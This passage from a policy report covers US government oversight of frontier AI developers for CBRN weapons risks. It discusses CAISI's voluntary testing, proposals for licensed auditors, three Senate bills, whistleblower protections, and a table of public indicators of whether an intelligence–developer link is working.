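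Participation in CAISI's work is voluntary, so the centre can do little about a developer that declines to take part. The Next Web describes CAISI's power over companies as reputational and political, and argues that a government known to favour light regulation cannot easily threaten them. That argument is weaker since June 2026, when the government, without a new law, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

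Another proposal, published by the Belfer Center, would have licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards using standards set by the government. Auditors could work faster than a small agency and compete on skill, but they could also attract customers by being lenient. Few would know enough about secret weapons programmes to judge the hardest questions.

A sensible law would require tests of the most capable models and leave regular threat discussions voluntary. Officials can compel a company to hand over a model for a test and can check whether it did, but they cannot easily compel an engineer to mention a vague worry or suggest an explanation for a strange pattern. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar distinction between incident reports, which are formal notices to an authority, and information sharing, which depends on a continuing relationship.

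### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a broad federal law on AI. The Congressional Research Service describes three relevant Senate bills:

- **S. 3952** would have NIST set standards and build tools for evaluating AI, and includes measures against its use to develop chemical, biological and radiological threats.
- **S. 4069** would have NIST set standards that make biological data ready for use in AI models.
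- **S. 4363** would have the next national biodefence assessment consider engineered biology and how to update the relevant laws.

Of the three bills, S. 3952 comes closest to filling one of the gaps, because it could strengthen testing. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none would create a secret channel between developers and intelligence agencies. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

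The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report that their company is mishandling a serious danger to public safety or national security. A Republican senator and a Republican representative introduced it with Democratic support in May 2025, but it had not advanced beyond committee by that November, according to Egan and colleagues. Such a law would be useful even with a fusion centre, because managers at the companies that help run the centre may withhold information from it.

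### How an outsider could judge whether a link works

Journalists, legislators and researchers will not see the secret part of the exchange, but if the exchange works, it should leave evidence they can check. The number of briefings alone can mislead, because an agency could hold 20 that change nothing. The most convincing evidence is a safeguard that a developer changed because of something it learned, and safety work that continued through a political dispute.

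| Sign | What a working link would show | Public position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A law or directive names who tests for each kind of weapon | The presidential directive that did so is no longer in force |
| Money | A stable budget that matches the work | About $11 million for CAISI, with $28 million requested |
| Coverage | Every leading developer takes part, and tests include internal models | Five developers have announced agreements with CAISI; coverage of internal models is unclear |
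| Timing | CBRN tests finish before release or wide internal use | Developers publish few dates |
| Two-way traffic | Yearly totals of briefings and referrals, and the share that received a reply | No known figures for CBRN threats |
| Effect | Developers name safeguards that they changed after a test or warning | OpenAI and Anthropic gave examples in 2025 |
| People | Permanent leaders, and a cleared contact and deputy at each developer | CAISI had no permanent leader in November |
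| Practice | A joint CBRN exercise each year, with the time taken to reach a decision | No known results |
| Outside review | Cleared reviewers publish an unclassified summary | No known example |
| Endurance | Testing and warnings continue during a commercial or political dispute | CAISI kept working with Anthropic in 2026, but the NNSA paused work that used its models |
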